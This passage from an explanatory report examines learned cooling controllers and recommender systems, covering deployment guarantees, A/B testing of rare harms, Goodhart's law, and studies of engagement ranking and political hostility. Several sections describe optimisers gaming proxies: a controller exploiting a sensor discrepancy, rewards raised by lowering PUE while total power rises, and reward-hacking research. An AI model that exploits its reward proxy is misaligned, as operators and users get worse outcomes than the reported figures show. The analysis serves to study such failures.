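The formal guarantee is weaker than these results:

$$P(\text{deployed and unsafe}) \le 0.10$$

The guarantee allows an average of ten unsafe deployments per 100 candidates. If the procedure deploys only 40 of the 100, a quarter of the controllers in use could be unsafe. If only ten of the 100 were unsafe, a rule that deployed every candidate would also satisfy the guarantee. An operator needs to know what share of deployed controllers are unsafe. The 4.4 per cent figure measures this share, but it comes from simulation and the proof does not guarantee it.

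The proof also requires the candidate to come from the same pool as the 500 controllers used for calibration, which the team trained with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random starting points. Jang and colleagues note that an operator who trains 50 controllers and submits the one that looks best violates this assumption. The contract must also match actual operating conditions. False approvals rose to 7.2 per cent when conditions differed from the contract by 10 per cent, and to 19.4 per cent when they differed by 30 per cent. Regular recalibration reduced the latter figure to 9.2 per cent. Jang and colleagues also recommend checking the simulator against the plant and using shadow mode.

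### What 2,000 hours without a violation can show

Zhan and colleagues reported more than 2,000 hours of control without a violation in a working data centre. If each hour has an independent probability p of containing a violation, the probability of 2,000 clean hours is (1 − p)^2000. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^{2000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{2000} = 0.0015$$

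This is one violation per 667 hours, or about 13 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean record alone cannot establish that. By the same calculation, ruling out more than one violation a year would take about 26,300 hours without a violation, or three years of continuous operation.

Hours in a server room are not independent, since a heatwave or a busy period can last for days. The table shows the effect of counting the clean record as fewer, longer observations.

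| Length of one independent observation | Number in 2,000 hours | Upper bound on the share with a violation | Equivalent over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 2,000 | 0.15% | 13 hours |
| Day | 83 | 3.5% | 13 days |
| Week | 12 | 22% | 11 or 12 weeks |

The number of bad periods stays about the same, but each could last far longer. A bad day might contain one brief violation or many hours of overheating.

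The violation-free record also includes periods when the learned controller ran only some of the cooling units, because the operator handed them over in stages. In the paper's main comparison, the learned controller ran every unit for 24 hours in one room and about 55 hours in the other. Those 79 hours alone would give an upper bound on the violation rate of one every 26 hours. Experience with four units is relevant to running all of them, but the conventional controllers on the remaining units may have compensated for the learned controller's mistakes.

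An operator can learn more from how close the temperature came to the limit than from a count of zero violations. A room that never exceeded 23°C under a 25°C limit is better evidence of safe control than one that repeatedly reached 24.9°C, although neither exceeded the limit. Even a wide margin is little evidence of how the controller would handle conditions that did not occur, such as a failed pump on the hottest day of the year.

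Savings are also hard to measure in a live trial because each controller starts from the temperatures that the previous one left behind. The two hours that the Trane analysts discarded after each handover would probably be too short for underfloor heating, which responds much more slowly. Manjavacas and colleagues give this slow response as one reason for not comparing controllers in the house. Running each controller for longer would reduce the carry-over, but it would also allow fewer switches between them and make the comparison more sensitive to changes in the weather.

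### Rare harm in A/B tests

A recommender gathers experience much faster than a cooling plant, but it can also harm many more people. If 100,000 users try a new policy and none suffers a certain serious harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of that harm is three cases per 100,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million users would still have 3,000 cases.

An A/B test usually has to detect an increase in a harm that already occurs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

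$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

users. If 10 per cent of users click on something and the new policy raises this to 12 per cent, about 3,800 users per group are enough. If one user in 10,000 reports serious distress and the policy raises this by the same proportion, to 1.2 in 10,000, each group needs about 4.3 million.

Testing on 100,000 users limits how many people a bad policy exposes to harm, but under that policy the company would expect 12 reports of distress instead of 10, a difference that chance can easily produce. A small first test can catch crashes and large increases in complaints. Detecting a modest rise in a rare harm requires a much larger test, and more people experience the harm while it runs.

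Checking many guardrail metrics makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent metrics and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, a harmless policy has a 64 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm. The company can require stronger evidence before it reacts, but it will then miss more real harm.

Off-policy methods can make a test more sensitive without adding users. When two policies would show every item with the same probability, the user's response adds noise but no information about the difference between them. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) gives such cases zero weight. If two policies make identical choices in 90 per cent of decisions, ignoring those decisions could remove roughly nine-tenths of the variance. But the method treats decisions as independent, so it suits clicks much better than effects that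 build up as a user's habits change.

### When users affect one another

The standard analysis assumes that the policy one user receives does not affect anyone else. This is often false on a service where people share videos. Suppose a new policy makes each user watch two more minutes a day, and the extra videos they share would add another minute for everyone after a full launch. If half the users get the new policy in a test, the extra sharing adds only half a minute, but it does so in both groups. The test therefore measures a difference of two minutes, although a full launch would add three.

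Harm can spread in the same way. If a new policy promotes insulting posts, the people insulted may be in the control group, and their distress makes the policy look better by comparison. Creators also react to what a recommender promotes. They have little reason to change their videos for a policy that reaches 1 per cent of the audience, but they may change them a great deal after a full launch.

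Companies can reduce this interference by assigning each region or group of friends to a single policy, but the test then has far fewer independent units. A million users in 50 regions may provide little more information than 50 observations if people in each region behave alike. Companies can also switch an entire market back and forth between policies, as the Trane trials did with the plants, but effects that last for weeks then carry over from one period to the next.

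### Long-run holdout groups

A holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the old policy for months after a launch, can reveal slower effects. For example, a new policy might raise watch time per user by 1 per cent but cause an extra 0.2 per cent of the remaining users to leave each month. After two weeks, the extra loss would be about 0.1 per cent of users, which most tests would miss. After a year, it would be 2.4 per cent, and total watch time would be 1.4 per cent lower than under the old policy.

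The slow effect also becomes easier to detect. If 95 per cent of users would normally remain after two weeks, detecting the early loss takes more than 800,000 users per group. If 60 per cent would normally remain after a year, about 19,000 per group are enough to detect the later loss. The analysis has to include the people who left. A comparison limited to active users would show only the 1 per cent gain in watch time, because it would exclude those whom the policy drove away.

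The old policy used for a holdout group has to be kept up to date for the comparison to stay fair. A policy frozen for a year has not been trained on new videos and would probably perform worse for that reason alone. The company can retrain the old policy on recent data while keeping its original objective, so that the comparison isolates the change in objective. It also has to decide in advance what would justify ending the experiment early, since users outside the holdout are exposed to the new policy if it turns out to be harmful.

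## What goes wrong when an energy controller optimises a proxy?

A controller that passes its tests has done well on the measures its operator chose. In a cooling plant, these measures closely match the goal, but the meter may not cover all the equipment, a sensor may read low, and the model that predicts energy use makes errors. A controller that compares up to 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes is likely to exploit these flaws, although nobody designed it to.

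### Goodhart's law and its forms

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus some error. The option with the best proxy score tends to have a favourable error, so it tends to do worse on the goal than on the proxy.

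In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in the unusual ones that optimisation leads to. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can withstand. Similarly, a model of a server room that fits well at normal airflow can fail when a controller halves the airflow.

In the causal form, acting on the system breaks the link between proxy and goal. A map of wind speeds shows where to build windmills, but building many of them slows the wind and makes the map inaccurate. Similarly, a controller could bring a thermostat's reading to its target by sending cold air to the vent beside it while the rest of the room stays warm.

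Manheim and Garrabrant add an adversarial form, in which someone with different aims exploits the measure. This can affect how a supplier reports savings, even if the controller works properly.

### How a large search exaggerates savings

Suppose 100,000 candidate settings would all use 500 kW, and a model predicts their power use with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 kW. The lowest prediction will be about 478 kW, because the largest underestimate among 100,000 predictions averages about 4.4 standard deviations. A controller that chooses this setting will save nothing, although the model predicts a saving of about 22 kW.

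The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of candidates searched. It is 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 candidates and 4.4 for 100,000. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) approximates it as √(2 ln N) for N candidates, which gives 4.8 for 100,000, a little too high.

Real candidates differ in true value, so the search usually achieves something. Let G be a candidate's true saving and M its predicted saving, both relative to the average candidate. If true savings and errors are independent and normally distributed, then

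$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_e^2}\, M$$

where σ_G is the standard deviation of the true savings and σ_e that of the errors. With σ_G = 10 kW and σ_e = 5 kW, the fraction is 0.8. The best of 100,000 candidates then looks 49 kW better than average and is really 39 kW better. The forecast is 10 kW too optimistic, but the controller was right to search.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. An engineer who knows the two standard deviations can multiply every predicted saving by 0.8. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change which candidate ranks first.

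The controller's choice changes when some predictions are less certain than others. Suppose all settings would really use the same energy, but the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 kW for familiar settings and 20 kW for ten unfamiliar ones. The best familiar candidate looks about 22 kW better than it is and the best unfamiliar one about 31 kW, so the controller would usually pick an unfamiliar setting. Subtracting one standard deviation from each predicted saving reduces these figures to 17 kW and 11 kW, so the controller would usually pick a familiar setting instead. If 10,000 of the settings were unfamiliar, the best of them would look 77 kW too good, and at 57 kW after the penalty it would still be chosen. A penalty of one standard deviation, which BCOOLER used, therefore works best when the search includes few unfamiliar settings.

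BCOOLER's penalty depends on how much its ten networks disagree, so it cannot correct an error that all ten share. With shared errors of 5 kW, the best of 100,000 equally good candidates would still look 22 kW better than it is. Luo and colleagues trained all ten networks on the same data, which makes shared errors likely. For example, ten networks trained on Trane's old records might all have learned to ignore the settings, and the penalty would have missed the error because the networks agreed.

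The exaggeration is also smaller when candidates have similar errors. Most of BCOOLER's candidates were close to the current settings, so if the network's prediction for one was too optimistic, its predictions for similar candidates probably were too. If 100,000 candidates behave like 100 independent ones, the exaggeration falls from 4.4 to 2.5 standard deviations. If every candidate has the same error, the forecast is wrong but the candidates are still ranked correctly. The figure of 4.4 is therefore close to the worst case for normally distributed errors of equal size, and the true figure for BCOOLER is unknown.

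Counting only the errors in one direction can also inflate an estimate of how much energy a plant wastes. In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) trained a model on a year of ten-minute records from the Frontier supercomputer to predict the power used by pumps, fans and other supporting equipment from the computing load, temperatures and flows. They counted any power above the prediction as waste and recorded zero waste when power fell below it, which gave a total of about 85 MWh for the year.

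The model's average error was 0.026 MW. If positive and negative errors balance, counting only the positive ones gives an average of 0.013 MW, or about 108 MWh over the 8,300 hours of records. Ordinary prediction error could therefore account for the whole estimate. Setting the negative differences to zero, which Jadhav and Liu describe as conservative, raises the estimate because negative errors no longer cancel positive ones.

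### When more optimisation makes the result worse

In the examples so far, searching more candidates never reduced the true saving, but it can when a few errors are very large. Suppose that, among the candidates whose true savings vary by 10 kW and whose ordinary errors vary by 5 kW, a fault makes one setting in 10,000 look 100 kW better than it is. A search of 100 candidates will rarely include a faulty setting, and the one it chooses will have a true saving of about 22 kW. A search of 100,000 will include about ten faulty settings and will choose one of them, with a predicted saving of about 117 kW and a true saving of about 14 kW.

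*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a general result for a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect. If large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and more common than equally large differences in the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an intermediate case, where the correlation among the top scores falls towards zero and further optimisation is useless but not harmful. In a plant, a stuck sensor or a mistaken unit can produce the rare, large errors that cause these failures.

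Reinforcement learning on a proxy can reduce the true reward even if the proxy contains no random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy as a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, and then along that side. Moving along the side may reduce the true reward.

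In a simple invented example, a controller can save x kW at the chillers and y kW at the fans, and the equipment permits only combinations with x + y/2 ≤ 10. The operator wants the largest total, x + y, but the reward counts only x. The controller starts with both savings at zero and raises x to 10 without affecting the fans, which saves 10 kW in total. After that, each extra kilowatt saved at the chillers makes the fans use two more. At x = 12, the fans use 4 kW more than they did at the start and the total saving has fallen to 8 kW, although the reward is still rising.

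Karwowski and colleagues prove when such a step could be harmful. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy R₁ and the true reward. Moving from policy A to policy B cannot reduce any true reward within that angle if

$$\frac{J_1(B)-J_1(A)}{\text{distance from } A \text{ to } B} \ge \sin\theta\;\lVert R_1\rVert$$

J₁ is the expected proxy reward and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, the angle between x and x + y is 45 degrees, so the right-hand side is 0.71. The first movement gains one unit of proxy per unit of distance, which is safe. The movement along the limit gains one unit over a distance of √5, or 0.45 per unit, so it might reduce the true reward, as it does here. A small proxy gain for a large change in behaviour is a warning sign that the true reward may be falling.

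The team also ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. It generated pairs of true and proxy rewards, optimised the proxy increasingly hard and recorded the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The fall was less severe for policies with shorter planning horizons. Stopping early prevented every fall but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3 per cent figure comes from randomly generated rewards, so it cannot be applied to cooling plants, whose designers choose a reward because it is close to the goal.

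*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable optimiser of an imperfect proxy does serious harm, but a sufficiently limited one can still improve on present performance. A controller that changes 12 settings within fixed ranges is a very limited optimiser, so the failures caused by its imperfect proxy will probably be wasted energy, worn machines and uncomfortable rooms.

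### Power usage effectiveness as a target

Data-centre operators commonly report power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. With computing power I and overhead O, which is mainly cooling and electrical losses,

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{I+O}{I} = 1 + \frac{O}{I}$$

A perfect score is 1. The ratio falls when overhead falls, but also when the electricity used for computing rises. That figure includes the electricity used by the servers' own fans.

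In this example with invented numbers, a site uses 1.00 MW for computing and 0.20 MW for overhead, so its PUE is 1.20. The controller lets the supply air get warmer, which saves 0.03 MW of cooling. The server fans speed up to compensate, using an extra 0.04 MW. Computing power is now 1.04 MW and overhead is 0.17 MW. PUE has fallen to 1.16, so a controller rewarded for lowering PUE would receive a higher reward, even though total power use has risen from 1.20 to 1.21 MW.

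The extra fan power would improve PUE even if cooling used no less power. With computing power at 1.04 MW, overhead could rise to 0.208 MW before PUE exceeded 1.20.

PUE can also worsen when a site saves energy. Suppose half of the 0.20 MW overhead is fixed and the rest varies with the computing load. Switching off idle servers that draw 0.10 MW cuts the site's total from 1.20 to 1.09 MW, but PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.21. Jadhav and Liu report the same pattern in measurements from Frontier, where PUE stayed near 1.05 for most of 2023 but rose noticeably when the computing load was very low, because the pumps and fans had a fixed minimum consumption. A site can therefore report a better PUE in a busy month without improving its cooling.

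Jadhav and Liu estimated how much energy Frontier could save with coolant up to 1.5°C warmer and slightly lower flow rates. They held the computers' power draw fixed, so the estimate leaves out any increase there. They found that up to 96 per cent of the 85 MWh was recoverable, which is about 0.08 per cent of the electricity the computers used. A rise of that size in the computers' power draw would cancel the saving. Frontier cools its processors directly with liquid, so server fans should matter less there than in an air-cooled hall.

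The production trial in the Chinese data centre used a similar ratio of cooling energy to server energy. If the servers' fans had increased the servers' 580 kW draw by 1 per cent, the extra 5.8 kW would have outweighed the 5 kW saving while slightly improving the ratio. There is no evidence that this happened, but the ratio alone could not have shown it.

### A limit measured by a faulty sensor

In one documented case, the controller BCOOLER optimised a sensor reading by choosing a 47°F chiller setpoint. The master sensor read 2°F lower than the sensor inside the chiller, so the water met the 45°F limit according to the master sensor.

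Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting for a miscalibrated sensor, but the readings do not show which of the two was wrong.

| Source of the 2°F difference | True temperature at the 45°F setpoint | True temperature at the 47°F setpoint | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F high | 43°F | 45°F | Ends needless cooling |
| Each sensor is wrong by 1°F | 44°F | 46°F | Exceeds the limit by 1°F |
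| Master sensor reads 2°F low | 45°F | 47°F | Exceeds the limit by 2°F |

The pair of readings is the same in all three rows. BCOOLER would choose 47°F in every case because its constraint refers to the master reading. A third thermometer of known accuracy would show which row is correct.

Luo and colleagues give some reason to suspect the chillers' sensors, whose readings jumped once when technicians recalibrated them. But they do not say that the recalibration addressed the same 2°F difference, and they note that even accurate sensors may disagree slightly because they measure the water at different places.

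The old setpoint of 45°F had left an unplanned margin of 2°F on the master reading, which would have protected the building if the master sensor was reading low. A controller that saves energy by moving up to each limit removes such margins. If its sensors are as likely to read low as high, it will actually break about half of the limits it appears to reach exactly.

Recalibration can also make a correct adjustment wrong. Suppose the chiller's sensor did read high and a technician repairs it overnight. A setpoint of 47°F now produces water at 47°F, but in the controller's training data it still corresponds to 45°F. Each day adds little new data, so the networks might take some time to adjust, although the automatic return to Trane's rules would limit a large breach.

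### Costs that the reward leaves out

A controller may waste any resource that its reward omits and its limits do not protect. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* reviewed 28 studies of control methods and found none that accounted for water consumption or for the emissions from making the equipment. One person coded the studies from their abstracts, so a study that mentioned water only in its main text would have counted as omitting it. The finding also applies to research papers rather than industry, where Meta, for example, reported both the water and the fan energy its controller saved.

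Evaporating water removes heat efficiently, but it uses about 1.5 cubic metres of water per megawatt-hour of heat. A controller that can choose between evaporative and dry cooling will tend to use more water if its objective includes only electricity. The review cites evidence of this trade-off in hot, dry climates.

It is less clear whether BCOOLER increased water use. It often ran the cooling towers harder to produce colder water for the chillers, and its reward did not include water use. But the chillers then used less power, so the towers had slightly less heat to remove. Metering the towers' water use could show which effect was larger.

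BCOOLER's reward also covered only the chiller plant. It excluded the fans that blow air across the cooling coils elsewhere in the building, which may have to move more air when the water is warmer. Suppose a plant that uses 500 kW saves 50 kW, but the building needs 5 per cent more airflow. Fan power rises with the cube of airflow, so fans that used 200 kW would need about 32 kW more, offsetting nearly two-thirds of the saving. The trials' published savings also cover only the plant, so they cannot be used to tell whether energy use shifted to the fans.

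Each chiller could start and stop only once in two hours, which partly protected it from wear, but a chiller that used to start twice a day could still start 12 times a day. More frequent starts might also shorten the life of pump and cooling tower motors, but this is a hypothesis, because Luo and colleagues do not compare how often the two controllers switched equipment.

They do state that occupants remained as comfortable as before. Their evidence is that the controller respected the managers' limits about as often as Trane's rules did, but this is itself a proxy for comfort. Warmer chilled water could leave most rooms unaffected while a sunny corner room, whose cooling valve is already fully open, becomes too hot. Warmer water also removes less moisture from the air, so a building could feel more humid at the same temperature. Both failures are plausible but have not been observed. Sensors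 in a few central rooms would not detect the overheated corner room, and thermometers anywhere in the building would not detect the extra humidity.

A cheaper service may also attract more use. The same review defines the net saving as

$$\Delta E_{net} = \big[E(\pi_0,\mu_0)-E(\pi,\mu_0)\big] - \big[E(\pi,\mu_\varepsilon)-E(\pi,\mu_0)\big], \qquad \mu_\varepsilon=\mu_0(1+\varepsilon\delta)$$

Suppose a controller cuts a site's energy use from 100 to 97 GWh and makes computing 1 per cent cheaper. The effect on demand depends on ε, the percentage by which demand for computing grows for each 1 per cent fall in its cost. If ε = 1, the extra demand adds 0.97 GWh, so about two-thirds of the saving remains. If ε = 3, almost none remains. None of the 28 studies reports a saving net of extra demand, and the review found no data from which to estimate ε, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

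### Savings against a weak baseline

A percentage saving depends on the baseline controller as much as on the learned one. A learned controller that runs a plant on 425 kW saves 15 per cent compared with old rules that use 500 kW, but less than 6 per cent compared with well-tuned rules that use 450 kW. Trane's engineers tuned their baseline before the BCOOLER trials, which makes those savings more credible than most.

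Two studies of Frontier show how much the choice matters. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) used a simulation calibrated on the same year of records as their waste estimate. The plant ran its pumps at one fixed speed in winter and a higher one in summer, and the water flow was 2.9 times the minimum needed for safe temperatures. Pump power rises roughly with the cube of flow, so slowing the pumps saves a lot of energy. In the simulation, a formula that adjusted only the flow saved 20.4 per cent of the energy. Adjusting the water temperature as well saved 27.8 per cent, with limits on how fast the equipment could change.

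The waste estimate used the plant's own typical behaviour as its baseline, and the 85 MWh it found was at most about 2 per cent of the supporting equipment's energy. If a plant always pumps too much water, a model trained on it will predict that flow as normal and miss most of the waste. The simulation instead compares the same plant with what its physics would allow. A learned controller tested at Frontier could probably report a saving above 20 per cent, but most of that saving would come from slowing the pumps, which requires no learning.

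Published savings are hard to compare for the same reason. The review of data-centre studies cites reported savings of roughly 2 to 89 per cent for machine learning and 5 to 90 per cent for simple rules of thumb. These ranges are too wide and too similar to rank the methods. According to the review, studies also often leave the baseline unspecified.

A supplier paid a share of the savings would also benefit from a wasteful baseline. Manheim and Garrabrant call a related failure the cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The trials described here give no evidence that anyone manipulated a baseline, but a building owner who signs such a contract would be wise to have someone other than the supplier tune the old controls first.

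## What does optimising for engagement do to users?

Engagement means the responses a service can record, such as clicks, likes, shares, replies and watch time. Recommender companies use it as a proxy for how much people value what they see. The proxy can fail even when the measurements are accurate. For example, a service may correctly record the watch time of a viewer who wishes they had stopped an hour ago.

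Engagement measures can be quite indirect. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). People linger on things that appal them as well as things that delight them, so lingering doesn't show whether a user liked the tweet.

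### Impulse and considered choice

Recommenders learn mostly from what people choose (their revealed preferences) rather than what they say they want (their stated preferences), because every session produces clicks and few users answer surveys. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this favours impulse over considered judgement, because fast emotional reactions are more frequent and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier for a model to predict.

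Suppose a user clicks on 9 of every 100 angry posts and is glad to have read 3 of them. The same user clicks on 6 of every 100 practical guides and is glad to have read 5. A system trained on clicks would show angry posts, while one trained on what the user was glad to have read would show guides.

Lerman offers an argument without new data, and the same behaviour can have a more innocent explanation, since some people deliberately seek out heated content. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through links on other sites or their own subscriptions, although many researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there. Stated preferences are imperfect too, since people may ask for documentaries because they want to be the kind of person who watches them.

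Engagement can also differ from what users want because some effects on users appear slowly. Mladenov and colleagues cite one study in which the number and quality of advertisements changed how readily people clicked on them over a period of months. In another study they cite, making YouTube's recommendations more varied slowly changed how much people used the service. An analyst who looked only at the first week would have missed most of either effect.

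### Chocolate and kale

Mladenov and colleagues describe this tension with a deliberately simple model. A recommender can show "chocolate", which is immediately appealing but lowers satisfaction over time, or "kale", which is less appealing but raises it. The user's experience so far is a running total p:

$$p_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\beta p_t + 1 & \text{after kale}\\ \beta p_t - 1 & \text{after chocolate}\end{cases} \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau p}}$$

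Here β sets how slowly old experiences fade, s is satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ is how strongly satisfaction responds to experience. Expected engagement with an item is sμ, where μ is the item's immediate appeal. Satisfaction multiplies the appeal of both kinds of item, so chocolate always has higher expected engagement at the next step. A policy that maximises only next-step engagement will always choose chocolate.

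Suppose chocolate has an appeal of 10 minutes and kale 8, with β = 0.999 and τ = 0.001. A new user starts at p = 0 and s = 0.5, so chocolate gets 5 minutes of engagement and kale 4. If the service shows only chocolate, satisfaction eventually falls to 0.27 and each recommendation gets 2.7 minutes. If it shows only kale, satisfaction rises to 0.73 and each recommendation gets 5.8 minutes. But chocolate gets more engagement for roughly the first 250 recommendations, so a short A/B test would favour the worse policy.

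Planning ahead helps only if the horizon is long enough. Recommending kale to the new user once reduces viewing by 60 seconds now. The table shows how much future viewing that recommendation adds, after discounting, if the service continues to recommend kale.

| Discount factor per recommendation | Later viewing gained from choosing kale once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 seconds | Chocolate |
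| 0.99 | 22 seconds | Chocolate |
| 0.999 | 115 seconds | Kale |

Tencent's deployed system used a discount factor of 0.95 and Pinterest's used 0.75. With numbers like these, both would behave like the short-sighted policy.

A recommender that maximises long-term engagement still serves both kale and chocolate. When Mladenov and colleagues calculated the long-term value of each choice in their own version, kale was better at low satisfaction and chocolate was better above a certain level. The recommender therefore rebuilds satisfaction when it is low, then lets it fall somewhat in exchange for more engagement.

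Such a policy is also hard to learn, because the two choices differ little in long-term value. Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the measurement of satisfaction and ran a standard learning algorithm ten times. The estimated values of chocolate and kale became practically indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels, and the resulting policies were very poor. They propose making the policy repeat a choice several times in a row, or penalising it for switching. In the example with a discount factor of 0.999, kale is worth 55 seconds more than chocolate, a difference that an estimation error of a few minutes would hide. Twenty kale recommendations in a row are worth about 18 minutes more, which is much easier to detect.

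The model assumes that satisfied users watch more. If dissatisfied people keep watching out of habit, even a policy that weights future viewing as heavily as present viewing would not benefit from choosing kale. The studies of advertising and variety measured behaviour, so they show that slow changes occur but not that satisfaction causes them.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect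 of which accounts the person chose to follow.

The team measured effects in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological set. If the ratings were normally distributed, an effect of 0.24 would put the average ranked tweet at about the 59th percentile of chronological tweets.

| Rating | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
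| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| "I want to see tweets like this", all tweets | +0.06 |
| "I want to see tweets like this", political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers slightly preferred engagement ranking to chronological order overall, and it made them happier as well as angrier. However, they preferred the chronological selection of political tweets. Milli and colleagues point out that Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement ranking increased time on the service. For political tweets, the ranking that increased time spent was therefore not the one readers said they preferred.

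The team also re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The top ten contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's selection. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore reinforce people's existing views, although there were few tweets to choose from and Twitter's ranking had supplied about half of them.

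The audit measured each person at only one point in time, so it captures immediate reactions better than lasting ones. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated 20 tweets one by one, which is very different from scrolling past them.

### Turning a ranking off, and turning it on

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested longer exposure on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for a sample of consenting users, who then spent much less time on the platforms. These users saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, although those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. The usual ranking had evidently been reducing users' exposure to some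 of the content that critics blame it for spreading.

According to Milli and colleagues, the change had no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party), measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. They also cite a companion study in which reshared posts spread political news without detectably changing beliefs or opinions.

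A later experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests one reason why switching a ranking off may have so little effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The sample was nearly 5,000 users, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

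Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and more conservative on several issues. According to figures quoted from Gauthier and colleagues, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Users who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Partisanship and affective polarisation did not change detectably.

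According to a summary of *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after it was turned off. So an experiment that only turns a ranking off can miss effects the ranking has already had. This may help explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, but those are different services and the election came three years earlier.

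The X result also doesn't isolate the effect of engagement optimisation. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the feed showed more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. An engagement target could produce that mix, but so could the company's other ranking choices. Users may or may not regard a change in their political opinions as a harm.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

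Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, re-ranked hostile political posts on X and left the rest of the feed alone. They worked without the company's cooperation, using a browser extension that intercepted each person's feed and re-ordered it within about three seconds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

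The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the feed was unaltered for the first three. Of the 1,256 participants who finished, 727 were in a trial that pushed hostile posts far down the feed and 529 were in a trial that added more of them. Each trial had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
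|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure, compared with controls | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. But the intervals almost reach zero, and a 91 per cent cut changed warmth by about as much as a 23 per cent increase, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the effect grows with exposure. The changes in anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey at the end.

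The commercial cost is less clear. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In the later published study, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, users with the cleaner feed spent slightly less time on it and gave fewer likes. If removing hostility reduces engagement, a ranker trained on engagement would tend to keep it.

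This experiment shows how hostile posts affect readers, regardless of why the posts appeared in their feeds. The Twitter audit found that engagement ranking selected more hostile tweets than chronological order did. Together, the two studies make it plausible that optimising for engagement contributes to dislike between parties. But the studies define hostility differently, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. Because political posts as a whole get more engagement than non-political ones, they infer that an engagement ranker amplifies hostile posts.

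### A sleep reminder that increased night-time use

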